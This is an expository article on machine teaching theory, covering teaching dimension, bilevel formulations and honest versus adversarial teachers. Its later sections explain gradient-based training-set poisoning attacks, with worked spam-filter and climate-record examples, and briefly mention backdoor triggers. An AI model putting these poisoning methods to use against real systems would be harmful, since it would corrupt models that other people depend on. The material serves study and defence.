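# Benevolent and adversarial teachers in the theory of machine teaching

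## Teachers, learners and teaching sets

Machine teaching is the branch of computer science that studies how to choose the examples from which a learner learns. Ordinary machine learning finds a model that fits a given set of data. Machine teaching is the inverse problem, which Xiaojin Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model.

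A learner is anything that turns data into a belief or a model, such as a program that fits a line to points, a spam filter that adjusts to incoming mail, or a student who looks at rocks and works out which ones are igneous. In the simplest versions of the theory, the learner is a rule that always produces the same model from the same set of examples. A teacher knows this rule and can influence the learner only by choosing the examples. The examples it chooses form the teaching set, and the model it wants the learner to end with is the target model.

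*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of why someone who already has a model would teach it to a learner. A geologist knows the correct boundaries between rock types but can only convey them by showing samples, and well-chosen samples convey them faster. An attacker who knows how a spam filter adapts to new mail sends it specially designed messages until certain spam gets through. Both are teachers in the technical sense, which doesn't imply goodwill.

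### The threshold example

Researchers were studying who picks the examples before the field was called machine teaching. In *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993) considered examples picked by the learner, a helpful teacher or an adversary, or drawn at random. A toy problem that Zhu has used in several papers shows most clearly how much this choice matters.

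In one example, each number from 0 to 1 has the label 0 if it is below a threshold and 1 otherwise. The learner tries to locate the threshold to within 0.001. The threshold is 0.3, but the learner does not know this.

If the examples arrive at random, *n* of them divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces about 1/*n* long. The learner knows only that the threshold lies in the piece between the highest number labeled 0 and the lowest number labeled 1. To shrink that piece to 0.001, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples. Most of them add no information, because the learner can already infer their labels. Once it has seen that 0.4 has the label 1, it knows that 0.8 does too.

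A learner that can ask questions does far better. It might first ask about 0.5, get the answer 1, and discard the upper half, then ask about 0.25, get the answer 0, and discard everything below 0.25. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries leave an interval of length 1/1,024.

A benevolent teacher, one whose own objective improves as the learner's belief becomes more accurate, needs two examples: 0.2995 with the label 0 and 0.3005 with the label 1. Every threshold that fits both lies within 0.001 of the truth. For an error of one millionth, the learner needs about a million random examples or about 20 queries, while the teacher still needs only two examples, placed closer together. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, attributes the gap between 10 queries and 2 examples to the learner's need to explore the boundary when it asks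 the questions, whereas a teacher can guide it there.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of teaching, because the count of two leaves out the work of finding the value 0.3. The comparison measures how little data a teacher needs to pass on a belief it already holds.

### Consistent learners and the teaching dimension

The example relied on an assumption about how the learner reacts to data. A hypothesis is a candidate model, here a possible position of the threshold. A consistent learner keeps only hypotheses that agree with every example it has seen. The set of hypotheses that survive is the version space. For a collection of hypotheses $\Theta$ and data $D$,

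$$VS(D) = \{\theta \in \Theta : \theta \text{ agrees with every example in } D\}.$$

In the threshold problem, the version space is the gap between the highest example labeled 0 and the lowest example labeled 1. New examples can only shrink a version space, so a teacher can guide a consistent learner only by eliminating hypotheses.

Some true examples teach much better than others. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compare two ways of teaching "even numbers": showing 2, 2 and 2, or showing 2, 18 and 202. Random draws with replacement from a finite stock of even numbers are equally likely to produce either. But the first set also fits the hypothesis "the number 2", and a learner would probably settle on that instead. A teaching set has to fit the target and rule out competing hypotheses.

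The teaching dimension counts how many examples this takes: it is the smallest number that leaves a consistent learner with only the target hypothesis. Several researchers arrived at the idea independently around 1990. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, whose journal version appeared in 1991, asked when a small number of examples can make every consistent learner arrive at the same concept. They called such a set of examples a "key". Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which a journal published in 1995, introduced the name "teaching dimension" and gave the definition for a whole class $C$ of hypotheses:

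$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every set of examples that singles out the hypothesis $c$. The inner minimum picks the smallest such set, and the outer maximum picks the hypothesis that is hardest to teach. Later work added other versions of the measure, and *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) lists several of them.

If the learner only has to label a finite list of points, the two points nearest a threshold, one on either side, teach it exactly, as Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Teaching a black-box learner*. One example is enough when all the points have the same label, but the class of thresholds as a whole has teaching dimension 2. On a continuous interval, no finite set of examples leaves exactly one threshold, because others always fit between the two nearest examples, though a teacher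 can place those examples close enough together to reach any precision it likes.

Goldman and Kearns worked out richer cases, such as rectangles on a square grid, where points inside the rectangle are positive and points outside are negative. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples, so the rectangle can be no smaller. Next to those corners, it then shows one negative point just outside each of the four sides, so the rectangle can be no larger. These six examples are enough to identify the rectangle however fine the grid is, although a grid of just 20 by 20 points holds 44,100 different rectangles.

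Even a very simple class can require many examples. Suppose there are 100 items and 101 hypotheses: "all items are positive" and, for each item, "all items are positive except this one". The teacher can teach any of the hypotheses with an exception by showing only the exceptional item. But to teach "all items are positive", the teacher must show all 100 items, because any item left out could be the exception. The class therefore has a teaching dimension of 100. Goldman and Kearns proved that removing "all items are positive" reduces it to 1.

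Shinohara and Miyano found a class of the same kind and concluded that natural examples can be more useful than any modest number of selected ones. This is possible because the two settings define success differently. Learning from random examples aims at a hypothesis that is probably nearly right, and in the class of 101, when the truth is "all", every hypothesis is wrong about at most one item in a hundred. Classic teaching aims at exact identification. A teacher who could accept a nearly correct hypothesis would have an easier job here too.

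Finding the best teaching set can be hard for the teacher as well. Each example rules out some rival hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that rule out all of them. Both papers showed that this is a version of a well-known covering problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A greedy teacher does reasonably well by showing, at each step, the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. Its set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

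### What the teacher has to know

A teacher in Goldman and Kearns's sense need not know which algorithm the learner runs, since the teaching set must work on every consistent learner. But it must know which hypotheses the learner considers, which is a strong requirement. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a learner that sorts items by a threshold on one of *k* features. Two examples are enough if the teacher knows which feature the learner uses. In one case they construct, a teacher that doesn't know the feature and receives no feedback must show all 2*k* items, because a different pair is decisive for each feature. A teacher that can quiz the learner between examples can avoid most of this increase, and its teaching set is larger than the best one only by logarithmic factors.

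Human teachers seem to sense this problem. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, which turned the task into a threshold problem. The theory recommends the two cards on either side of the boundary. Nobody did that. Twenty people began with the most graspable object, and the average lesson ran to about eight cards. (The robot was not in fact learning anything, which the participants did not know.)

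Khan and colleagues explain this without assuming that people are poor teachers, and I see no reason to dismiss their explanation.

Two objects of nearly equal graspability may differ a great deal in colour or weight, so a learner that pays attention to many features could easily mistake one of those for the feature being taught. That mistake is less likely with a toothbrush and a building. If the teachers pictured such a learner, starting with the extremes was the better choice.

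Consistency is an idealisation. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, point out that people and language models sometimes err when they check a hypothesis against an example. Someone who thinks 27 is prime will keep the hypothesis "prime numbers" when the example 27 should have eliminated it. The opposite error is worse, because a strictly consistent learner that wrongly discards the right hypothesis never recovers it.

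Telle and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a number divisible by exactly one of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and asked which one. In a separate test, they had measured how often the model made mistakes on each divisibility check. When the example was a number the model could check reliably, its error rate was below 10%, and often zero. When they chose examples without regard to the measured mistakes, the error rate could exceed 50%. Stronger models make almost no mistakes on arithmetic this easy, so these figures are of little use for judging them, but the best example for them still depends on what the particular learner can do with it.

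### The target as a message

Zhu and colleagues describe machine teaching as a coding problem. The teacher's message is the target model, but the teacher can send only data. The learner's algorithm is a fixed decoder that turns the data into a model. The teacher must find data that decode to the target and, if several sets do, send the one that requires the least effort. One can write this as an optimisation problem with the learner's own problem nested inside it.

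A small calculation shows how much depends on the decoder. Suppose the target is the line *y* = *x*, which has slope 1, and the learner considers only lines through the origin. If it uses ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, the single example (1, 1) teaches the slope exactly. Now suppose it uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for steep slopes. From one example (*x*, *y*) it computes the slope

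$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the example (1, 1) decodes to a slope of 1/2. To get a slope of 1 the teacher must send (1, 2), a point that is not on the line at all.

So a benevolent teacher may have reason to show a false example to give the learner a true belief. An honest teacher, restricted to correctly labelled examples, can get close to the true slope by choosing a point further out, but can never reach it exactly. The point (10, 10), for example, gives a slope of about 0.99. Honesty restricts which examples a teacher can show, and is separate from the teacher's motive.

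In the coding picture, the target need not be true. The decoder works on whatever data it receives, and the teacher's calculation is the same whether the message is true or false. Zhu's research page on machine teaching calls the subject "the control of machine learning" and lists a student's educational goal alongside the "nefarious model" that an attacker wants a system to build. The tutorial slides *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Singla and Zhu, 2017) list "persuasion", "attacking" and "poisoning" as synonyms for teaching.

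The learners so far have all been naive, meaning that they treat their data as if nobody had chosen them for a purpose. A teacher-aware learner also draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. In the threshold problem, as Zhu noted in 2013, such a learner might need only one example, which it could take to mark the threshold. The learner can safely make this inference only if the teacher is trying to help.

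A learner's final beliefs therefore depend on more than the data. They also depend on what the teacher wants, whether it may invent examples, change labels, or only select among true examples, and what the learner knows about the teacher, including whether there is one. It also matters where the teacher's goal enters the mathematics, and which of the two decides what the learner believes once each has done what it can.

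## How the teacher's goal enters the optimisation problem

The coding picture leaves open what the teacher counts as success and how much it will pay for it. Zhu and colleagues put both into one formula, with the learner's own training inside it as a constraint:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\;\; \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

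The teacher chooses the teaching set $D$, and the learner turns it into the model $\hat\theta$. The teaching risk measures how far this model is from what the teacher wants. The teaching cost measures the burden of using the data, such as the number of examples or the strain on a student's attention. The weight $\eta$ sets the trade-off between the two. Most learners find their model by solving a minimisation of their own, such as looking for the line with the smallest squared error, so the teacher's problem is bilevel, meaning that it has another optimisation problem as a constraint.

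The target model $\theta^*$ enters the problem through the risk, which might be the squared distance $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ between the learner's model $\hat\theta$ and the target. A teacher can also define the risk without a target model. For example, a driving instructor could use the pupil's error rate on a set of test questions and accept any model that scores well.

The threshold problem shows how $\eta$ affects the number of examples the teacher chooses. The true threshold is 0.3, the cost is the number of examples, and the risk is the largest error that a consistent learner could still make. With no examples, the learner might choose a threshold of 1, which is off by 0.7. The single example 0.3 with the label 1 rules out every threshold above 0.3 and leaves an error of at most 0.3. Two examples close together around the threshold leave almost no error. The teacher therefore compares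 totals of 0.7, 0.3 + $\eta$ and about 2$\eta$ for zero, one and two examples. It shows two examples if $\eta$ is below 0.3, one if $\eta$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, and none if $\eta$ is above 0.4.

Putting a price on error is often awkward, and Zhu and colleagues give two constrained forms that avoid it. A teacher can look for the cheapest sufficient lesson,

$$\min_{D}\; \text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) \le \varepsilon,$$

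or for the best lesson within a budget,

$$\min_{D}\; \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TeachingCost}(D) \le B,$$

with $\hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$ in both. In the threshold problem, a tolerance of 0.001 leads to the familiar pair of examples, and a budget of one example leads to the lesson at 0.3. An attacker who needs one particular message to pass a spam filter has a natural tolerance, while a tutor with an hour to fill has a natural budget.

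The forms are closely related. Any lesson that solves the weighted problem also requires the least teaching effort among lessons that leave no more risk than it does, because a lesson with less effort and no more risk would have had a lower weighted total.

### Risk, cost and permitted data

A naive learner runs the same algorithm whoever supplies the data, so the constraint stays the same when an attacker takes the tutor's place. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, describe a direct mapping from teacher to attacker. Their attacker solves

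$$\min_{D \in \mathbb{D},\,\hat\theta}\;\; R_A(\hat\theta) + E_A(D, D_0),$$

subject to the learner's training problem. Here $R_A$ is the attacker's risk, $D_0$ is the data set as it was before the attack, $E_A$ is the effort of turning $D_0$ into $D$, and $\mathbb{D}$ contains the data sets that the attacker is able to produce. The teacher's motive can affect all of these.

The teacher's goal most directly affects the risk. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) lists several forms that an attacker's risk can take. It can be infinite unless the learner arrives at exactly the target model, or it can grow with the distance from the target. It can also depend only on a single future case, such as whether the learner will classify a particular item as positive with enough confidence. A benevolent teacher could also use any of these forms.

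A tutor usually begins with no data, so its cost counts every example it shows. An attacker typically begins with data that someone else has collected, and large changes might expose the attack, so its cost measures the changes to the original. Zhu defines this cost as the distance between the poisoned data and the clean data, which could be the number of altered items or the total size of the alterations. The tutor's cost is the special case in which the original data set is empty and the distance counts items added or removed, so the distance equals the size of the teaching set.

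This difference is only a tendency. An attacker who faces no risk of detection may just want to use few examples, and Zhu lists a constant cost per example as one option for the attacker. Someone who corrects errors in an existing data set is benevolent, but each change still adds to their cost.

The data a teacher may use often depend more on circumstances than on motive. A tutor may have to choose from a fixed pool of real photographs because artificial items can look like nonsense to a human student, as Zhu and colleagues remark. An attacker may be unable to change the labels because human experts assign them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, calls an attack under this restriction "clean-label". The attacker instead makes small changes to the examples that a person wouldn't notice.

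### Five goals

Ridge regression, which fits the slope $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$ to a single example $(x, y)$, lets us compare teachers' goals numerically. If $\lambda = 1$, the true slope is 1, and the teacher shows one example at $x = 1$ with a label $y$ of its choice, the learner's slope is $y/2$.

| Goal | The teacher's outer problem | Label shown at $x=1$ | Slope learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the truth | $\min\,(\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{true}})^2$ | 2 | 1 |
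| Steer to a false target, here −1 | $\min\,(\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{false}})^2$ | −2 | −1 |
| Maximise the learner's error | $\max\,\text{Error}(\hat\theta)$ | as far from 2 as possible | no limit |
| Serve the teacher's own payoff | $\max\,U(\hat\theta)$ | depends on $U$ | depends on $U$ |
| Prevent learning | $\min\,\max\{0,\ \text{Error}(\theta_0)-\text{Error}(\hat\theta)\}$ | 0, for example | 0 |

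In the last row, $\theta_0$ is the model the learner has without any data, which for ridge regression is a slope of 0. The teacher's risk is then the accuracy the learner gains from the lesson.

An attacker with a false target solves the same optimisation problem as a tutor, but with a different target value. Each minimises the distance to the target and stops on reaching it. A method that finds the best lesson for a slope of 1 will also find the best lesson for a slope of −1 without modification.

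Maximising the error reverses the outer problem. The learner chooses the model with the smallest error on its training data, while the teacher chooses the training data that give this model the largest error on clean test data. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two levels have conflicting objectives, which makes the problem hard to solve. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the teacher) moves first and a follower (the learner) responds.

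Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, another survey, draw the same distinction. An indiscriminate attack, which tries to make the model bad at everything, maximises the outer loss. An attack on chosen test items minimises it, because the attacker wants a small error as measured against its own false labels. (The survey prints the formula for the chosen-item attack with a maximum, but the text beside it describes a minimisation, and that is the version that achieves the attacker's aim.)

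The reversal changes how an attacker behaves even in the ridge example. Suppose that the learner's data consist of one true example, (1, 1), from which it would get a slope of 1/2. An attacker may shift the label by an amount $\delta$ at a cost of $\eta\delta^2$. The slope becomes $(1+\delta)/2$. If the attacker wants a slope of −1, it minimises

$$\left(\frac{1+\delta}{2}+1\right)^2+\eta\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta=-\frac{3}{1+4\eta}.$$

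When changes carry no penalty, the teacher shifts the label by −3 and reaches its target exactly. As the penalty increases, the teacher gradually accepts a result further from the target.

An attacker who wants the largest error maximises

$$\left(\frac{1+\delta}{2}-1\right)^2-\eta\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta=-\frac{1}{4\eta-1} \quad \text{if } \eta>\tfrac14.$$

When the penalty weight is 1/4 or less, the problem for the attacker without a target has no optimal solution, because a larger shift always gains more than the penalty it adds. Only a limit on the permitted data can stop this attacker. At a weight of 0.3, the attacker without a target drives the slope to −2, while the attacker with a target gets it to about −0.2. At a weight of 1, the attacker without a target changes the slope less, leaving it at 1/3, compared with 0.2 for the attacker with a target. At a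 weight of 1/2, both attackers change the label from 1 to 0, so a defender who saw the altered data could not tell which goal the attacker had.

Many real attackers want the learner to classify most inputs correctly. Cinà and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a street-sign classifier to read one particular stop sign as a speed limit and all other signs correctly, since a classifier that failed everywhere would soon attract attention. The attacker therefore minimises the sum of two errors, one measured on ordinary signs with their true labels and one on the chosen sign with its false label. A benevolent teacher would also minimise the error on ordinary signs. In backdoor attacks too, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker has planted.

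Cinà and colleagues express all these attacks in one formula, a weighted combination of the error on ordinary cases and the error on target cases. The attacker's aim determines the signs. Some Bayesian models of teaching reduce the teacher's motive further, to a single exponent that is positive for a helpful teacher and negative for a misleading one.

A teacher who serves its own payoff need not aim to help or harm the learner. Mei and Zhu describe the attacker's aim as a model "profitable to the attacker", and profit may depend little on the size of the learner's error. Zhu makes this point with a learner that repeatedly chooses among several slot machines to find out which pays best. An adversary tampers with the payouts so that the learner keeps choosing one particular machine. That machine need not be the worst, and the adversary may not care how much the learner loses. If the machine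 were the best, the adversary and the learner would both want the learner to choose it.

Preventing learning is a more modest aim than maximising error. On a yes-or-no question, a learner that is always wrong has in a sense learned a great deal, because anyone who reverses its answers will always be right. A teacher who wants to prevent learning only needs the learner to do no better than it did before the lesson. One practical use of this goal is "unlearnable examples", data altered so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) describes them as a way to protect users' data and treats them as the special case in which the attacker may change the entire training set. A person who alters their own photographs before posting them, so that nobody can train a model on them, is technically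 an adversarial teacher, though few people would call this an attack.

### When several models fit the data

The formula so far assumes that the learner ends with a single model, but often several are possible. A consistent learner can choose any hypothesis in its version space, and the teacher may not know which one it will pick. Let $A(D)$ be the set of models that the learner might end with, and $R$ the teaching risk.

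The general theory of bilevel problems has two standard ways to handle such ties. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, define both for a leader and a follower. In the language of teaching, an optimistic teacher assumes that the learner will pick the model the teacher likes best, and a pessimistic teacher prepares for the one it likes least:

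$$\text{optimistic:}\;\; \min_{D}\,\min_{\theta\in A(D)} R(\theta), \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic:}\;\; \min_{D}\,\max_{\theta\in A(D)} R(\theta),$$

with the teaching cost added in either case. Optimism in this sense is an assumption about the learner and has nothing to do with goodwill. An optimistic attacker assumes that the learner will settle every tie in favour of the falsehood. A pessimistic attacker keeps adding data until no harmless model is left.

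The formula of Zhu and colleagues minimises over the data and the learner's model together. When several models solve the learner's problem equally well, the teacher therefore chooses among them, which is the optimistic reading. Mei and Zhu's version also allows this, since it requires only that the learned model be one of those solutions.

The classic teaching dimension is pessimistic. Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, define it for any learner that returns a set of models as

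$$TD_A(\theta^*)=\min_D |D| \quad\text{subject to}\quad A(D)=\{\theta^*\}.$$

Let the risk be 0 for the target and 1 for every other model. The pessimistic risk is the largest risk of any model in $A(D)$, so it is 0 only if $A(D)$ contains nothing but the target, which is the condition in the definition. The optimistic risk is the smallest risk of any model in $A(D)$, so it is 0 whenever $A(D)$ contains the target. Before a consistent learner has seen any data, $A(D)$ contains every hypothesis, including the target, so an optimistic teacher would conclude that it can teach the learner anything with no examples.

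In the class with 100 items and 101 hypotheses, a pessimistic teacher needs 100 examples to teach "all items are positive", while an optimistic teacher needs none. The pessimistic count is the useful one here because there is no reason to expect a consistent learner to guess right.

The pessimistic problem is harder to solve than the optimistic one. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as having in effect three levels: the leader's choice, the follower's best responses, and the worst of those responses for the leader. According to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025), game theorists more often use the pessimistic form, while optimisation specialists have preferred the optimistic one because it is simpler to handle. Stein and Zemkoho think the difference in difficulty may be smaller than people believed. They rewrite a class of pessimistic problems as ordinary single-level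 problems, and in preliminary tests algorithms based on their version could outperform existing methods. They also mention compromises in which the leader minimises a weighted average of the best and worst cases. This might suit a teacher who knows that its pupil usually guesses sensibly.

A pessimistic problem may have no best solution even when the optimistic one does, a difficulty Stein and Zemkoho also discuss. This happens in the threshold problem on a continuous interval, because for any pair of examples the teacher chooses, a closer pair would be better.

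Ridge regression avoids this issue because its penalty on steep slopes leaves exactly one best slope for every data set. With no data, that slope is 0, whereas any slope would be equally good under ordinary least squares.

### What a teacher can reach with true labels

The reachable set contains all the final beliefs that a teacher can produce in a given learner with the data it is allowed to use:

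$$\text{Reach}(\mathbb{D})=\{A(D) : D\in\mathbb{D}\}.$$

The set of models that a teacher can get the learner to learn depends on the learner and on the permitted data. The teacher's motive affects only which model in that set the teacher aims for.

Lu and colleagues studied reachability for an attacker who can add examples to a clean data set but cannot remove or change the existing ones. They call a model reachable if some set of added examples would make the average gradient zero at that model, so that training would no longer move it. For least squares, every slope is reachable, however small the share of added examples, and a ridge penalty doesn't change this. If 99 examples are all (1, 1), adding one example at (1, −199) lowers the average label to −1, and ordinary least squares then fits a slope of −1.

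Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions, is harder to manipulate. Each added example can pull against the clean data only so far in the relevant direction, no matter how extreme it is. Added examples therefore cannot produce some models until their share passes a threshold, which Lu and colleagues can calculate without training a model.

Zhu suggests that a general defence against attackers may be to limit their control over the learner, and adds that the same mathematics of control applies to personalised education. These remarks are in tension, because limiting control can also hinder a benevolent teacher. Suppose a ridge learner accepts a single example, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a label between −2 and 2. With regularisation weight $\lambda = 1$, a teacher can produce any slope from −1 to 1. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 shrinks the range to between −1/2 and 1/2. This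 stops an attacker from producing a slope of −1, but also stops a tutor from teaching the true slope of 1.

Restricting the teacher instead of the learner has a less even effect. Go back to $\lambda = 1$ and a true slope of 1, with no limits on $x$ or $y$. A teacher who may choose any label can reach every slope with one example. An honest teacher can show only points on the true line, so that $y = x$. From any number of such points, the learner computes

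$$\hat\theta=\frac{S}{S+1}, \qquad S=x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_n^2.$$

Since $S$ can be anything from 0 upwards, an honest teacher can reach every slope from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This holds for every honest teacher, whatever it wants. Each kind of teacher now has a best lesson:

| | May show any label | True labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, wants slope 1 | (1, 2) gives slope 1 | (10, 10) gives slope 0.99 |
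| Adversarial, wants slope −1 | (1, −2) gives slope −1 | (0, 0) gives slope 0 |

An adversarial teacher can also be honest without being benevolent. The one in the second column shows the learner nothing false, but the learner knows no more afterwards than it did before. Honesty does limit the damage, since this learner's slope can end up too small but never with the wrong sign.

The restriction also limits the benevolent teacher. If $x$ cannot exceed 1, a single true example gives a slope of at most 1/2, and the teacher needs at least 99 of them to reach 0.99, while the single false example (1, 2) gives exactly 1. But the false label works only if the teacher knows the learner's penalty. Given (1, 2), a learner with $\lambda = 2$ arrives at 2/3, and one with no penalty arrives at 2, twice the true slope. Zhu, Liu and Lopes note that no finite lesson can teach the target exactly to two ridge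 learners with different penalties.

Zhu and colleagues define an honest teacher as one who labels every example according to the target model. For a tutor, whose target is true, this means labelling every example truthfully. But an attacker who wanted to teach a slope of −1 could show (10, −10), label every point according to its false target, and still count as honest. Requiring correct labels therefore constrains an attacker only if the truth, rather than the teacher's target, determines what is correct.

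Under this restriction, a teacher's motive sometimes matters less than expected. Suppose the slope is the extra harvest from each kilo of fertiliser, and the teacher sells fertiliser. Its payoff rises with the slope the farmer believes in, accurate or not. If the seller may invent results, it will teach a slope of 5 or 50. If it must show true results, the highest slopes it can teach are just below 1, so it does exactly what a benevolent tutor would do.

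This agreement depends on the farmer's starting point. A ridge learner's estimate begins at 0, below the true slope, and every true example with a nonzero $x$ raises it. If the penalty pulled the farmer towards a slope of 2, true examples would lower the estimate, and the seller would do best to show none.

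## An adversarial teacher who may alter the data

An attacker who wants to alter a clean data set with little effort faces a bilevel problem, and such problems are NP-hard in general. Retraining the model to test each possible change would take too long. In 2015 Mei and Zhu found a faster method for a broad family of learners. They calculated how small changes in the data affect the trained model, then changed the data in the direction that helps the attacker.

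### Turning the nested problem into a gradient

The method starts by replacing the learner's training with equations. If a learner minimises a smooth, bowl-shaped function, it has reached the bottom exactly when the slope of that function is zero. Constraints on the model add a few more equations and inequalities, and together these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For ridge regression with one example $(x, y)$, the condition is

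$$f(y,\theta) = (x^2+\lambda)\,\theta - xy = 0.$$

The attacker's problem now contains an equation where it used to contain a second minimisation.

The attacker also needs to know how the trained model responds to the data. There is usually no formula for this, but the implicit function theorem supplies the rate of change. When the data shift slightly, the model has to shift too, so that $f$ stays at zero. This gives

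$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial D} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}.$$

In the ridge example, if the attacker can change only the label, the slope changes with the label at the rate $x/(x^2+\lambda)$. At $x=1$ and $\lambda=1$, raising the label by one unit raises the slope by half a unit.

The attacker then repeatedly moves the data a little way in the direction that lowers the sum of its risk and effort, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and retrains the learner. Suppose the attacker starts from the example (1, 1), wants a slope of −1 and counts changes as no effort. With a step length of 1, the total shift of the label is −1.5 after one step, −2.25 after two and −2.625 after three. Each step halves the remaining distance to the exact answer, −3.

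This procedure assumes that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm, including settings such as the strength of the penalty, which Mei and Zhu call a strong assumption. It also assumes that the learner's objective is convex (bowl-shaped) and that the learner doesn't know anyone has altered the data. The changes must be continuous, such as raising a measurement by 0.01, because the procedure follows a gradient, and there is none for a label that can only be "spam" or "not spam".

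Even when all this holds, a gradient method can stop at a poor solution. Suppose the attacker may move only the $x$ of the example (1, 1). The learner's slope is then $x/(x^2+1)$, which peaks at $x=1$, so small moves have almost no effect and the method stops where it began. Moving the point to $x=-1$ would give a slope of −1/2, much closer to the attacker's goal. Mei and Zhu proved that for one of their attacks, on a classifier called a support vector machine, the attacker's problem is itself convex, so the method cannot get stuck in this way.

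### Wine, spam and a frozen lake

The support vector machine learned to tell good wines from poor ones using 1,600 examples, each with 11 measurements. The hypothetical attacker could change the measurements but not the quality labels, and wanted to make alcohol look like the only thing that matters. Its target was the model that the same learner produces when the labels record only whether a wine has more alcohol than average. The computed attack reached this target with an effort of 370, where effort is proportional to the sum of the squared changes. A simple baseline, which changed each wine's measurements just enough for the target model to classify it comfortably, also reached the target but required an effort of 515.

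In the spam experiment, the learner was logistic regression, the data were 4,601 emails, and the attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". Setting the count of that word to zero in every email, the obvious approach, took an effort of 390. The computed attack took 232. It lowered the count in spam and raised it in ordinary mail until the word no longer distinguished them. Neither baseline was designed to save much effort, so the comparisons show that careless attacks waste a good deal of it, but they don't test the method severely.

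The third data set lists the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through these counts falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide the trend by altering the counts until the line is flat.

The cheapest way to do this depends on how the attacker counts its effort. Let $c_i$ be the distance of year $i$ from 1950, so that it runs from −50 to 50, and let $\delta_i$ be the number of days the attacker adds to that year. The slope changes by

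$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i c_i^2} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\delta_i}{85{,}850}.$$

To raise the slope by 0.1, the attacker needs $\sum_i c_i\delta_i$ to equal 8,585. Adding one day to the figure for 2000 contributes 50 to this sum, while adding one day to the figure for 1951 contributes 1.

If the attacker's penalty is based on absolute changes, changing a year's value by one day adds the same amount in any year. The attacker should then make all its changes where a day has the most effect, at the end of the record. If the penalty is based on squared changes, the first day changed in any year adds little, and each further day in that year adds more than the one before. The attacker should then make small changes in almost every year, in proportion to each year's influence, so that $\delta_i = 0.1\,c_i$.

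| Penalty | Years altered | Largest change | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | 100 | 5 days | 255 days | about 860 |
| Absolute changes | 1 | about 172 days | about 172 days | about 29,500 |

Mei and Zhu found both patterns in their data. Under the squared penalty the whole record pivoted, and under the absolute penalty only the last point moved. Anyone reading the record would notice an extra 172 days of ice in one winter. Changes of five days or less would be much harder to see, since the number of frozen days varies from year to year.

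If a faulty instrument had put a false trend into the record, a benevolent teacher could use the same adjustments to remove the trend's effect on the learner.

### Learners that change step by step

Many learners adjust their model slightly after every example, so a teacher has to plan a sequence of examples. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) treated this as a problem in optimal control. This branch of mathematics is used, for instance, to work out how to steer a spacecraft to a destination in the shortest time. The learner corresponds to the spacecraft, its current model to the spacecraft's position, and the examples to the controls. Lessard and colleagues mention an attacker, a defender who immunises a learner and a teacher who plans a curriculum as possible users of this approach.

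Their learner updates a list of weights $w$ by the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.01\,(y_t - w_t^\top x_t)\,x_t,$$

and the teacher may use inputs of length at most 1 and labels between −1 and 1. A greedy teacher picks, at each step, the example that brings the model closest to the target. On three test problems it needed 219, 241 and 310 steps, while teachers that planned the whole route needed 151, 153 and 259. The planned routes look roundabout. But the learner moves further when its prediction is further off, so a detour can be worthwhile if it leads through a region where examples have more effect.

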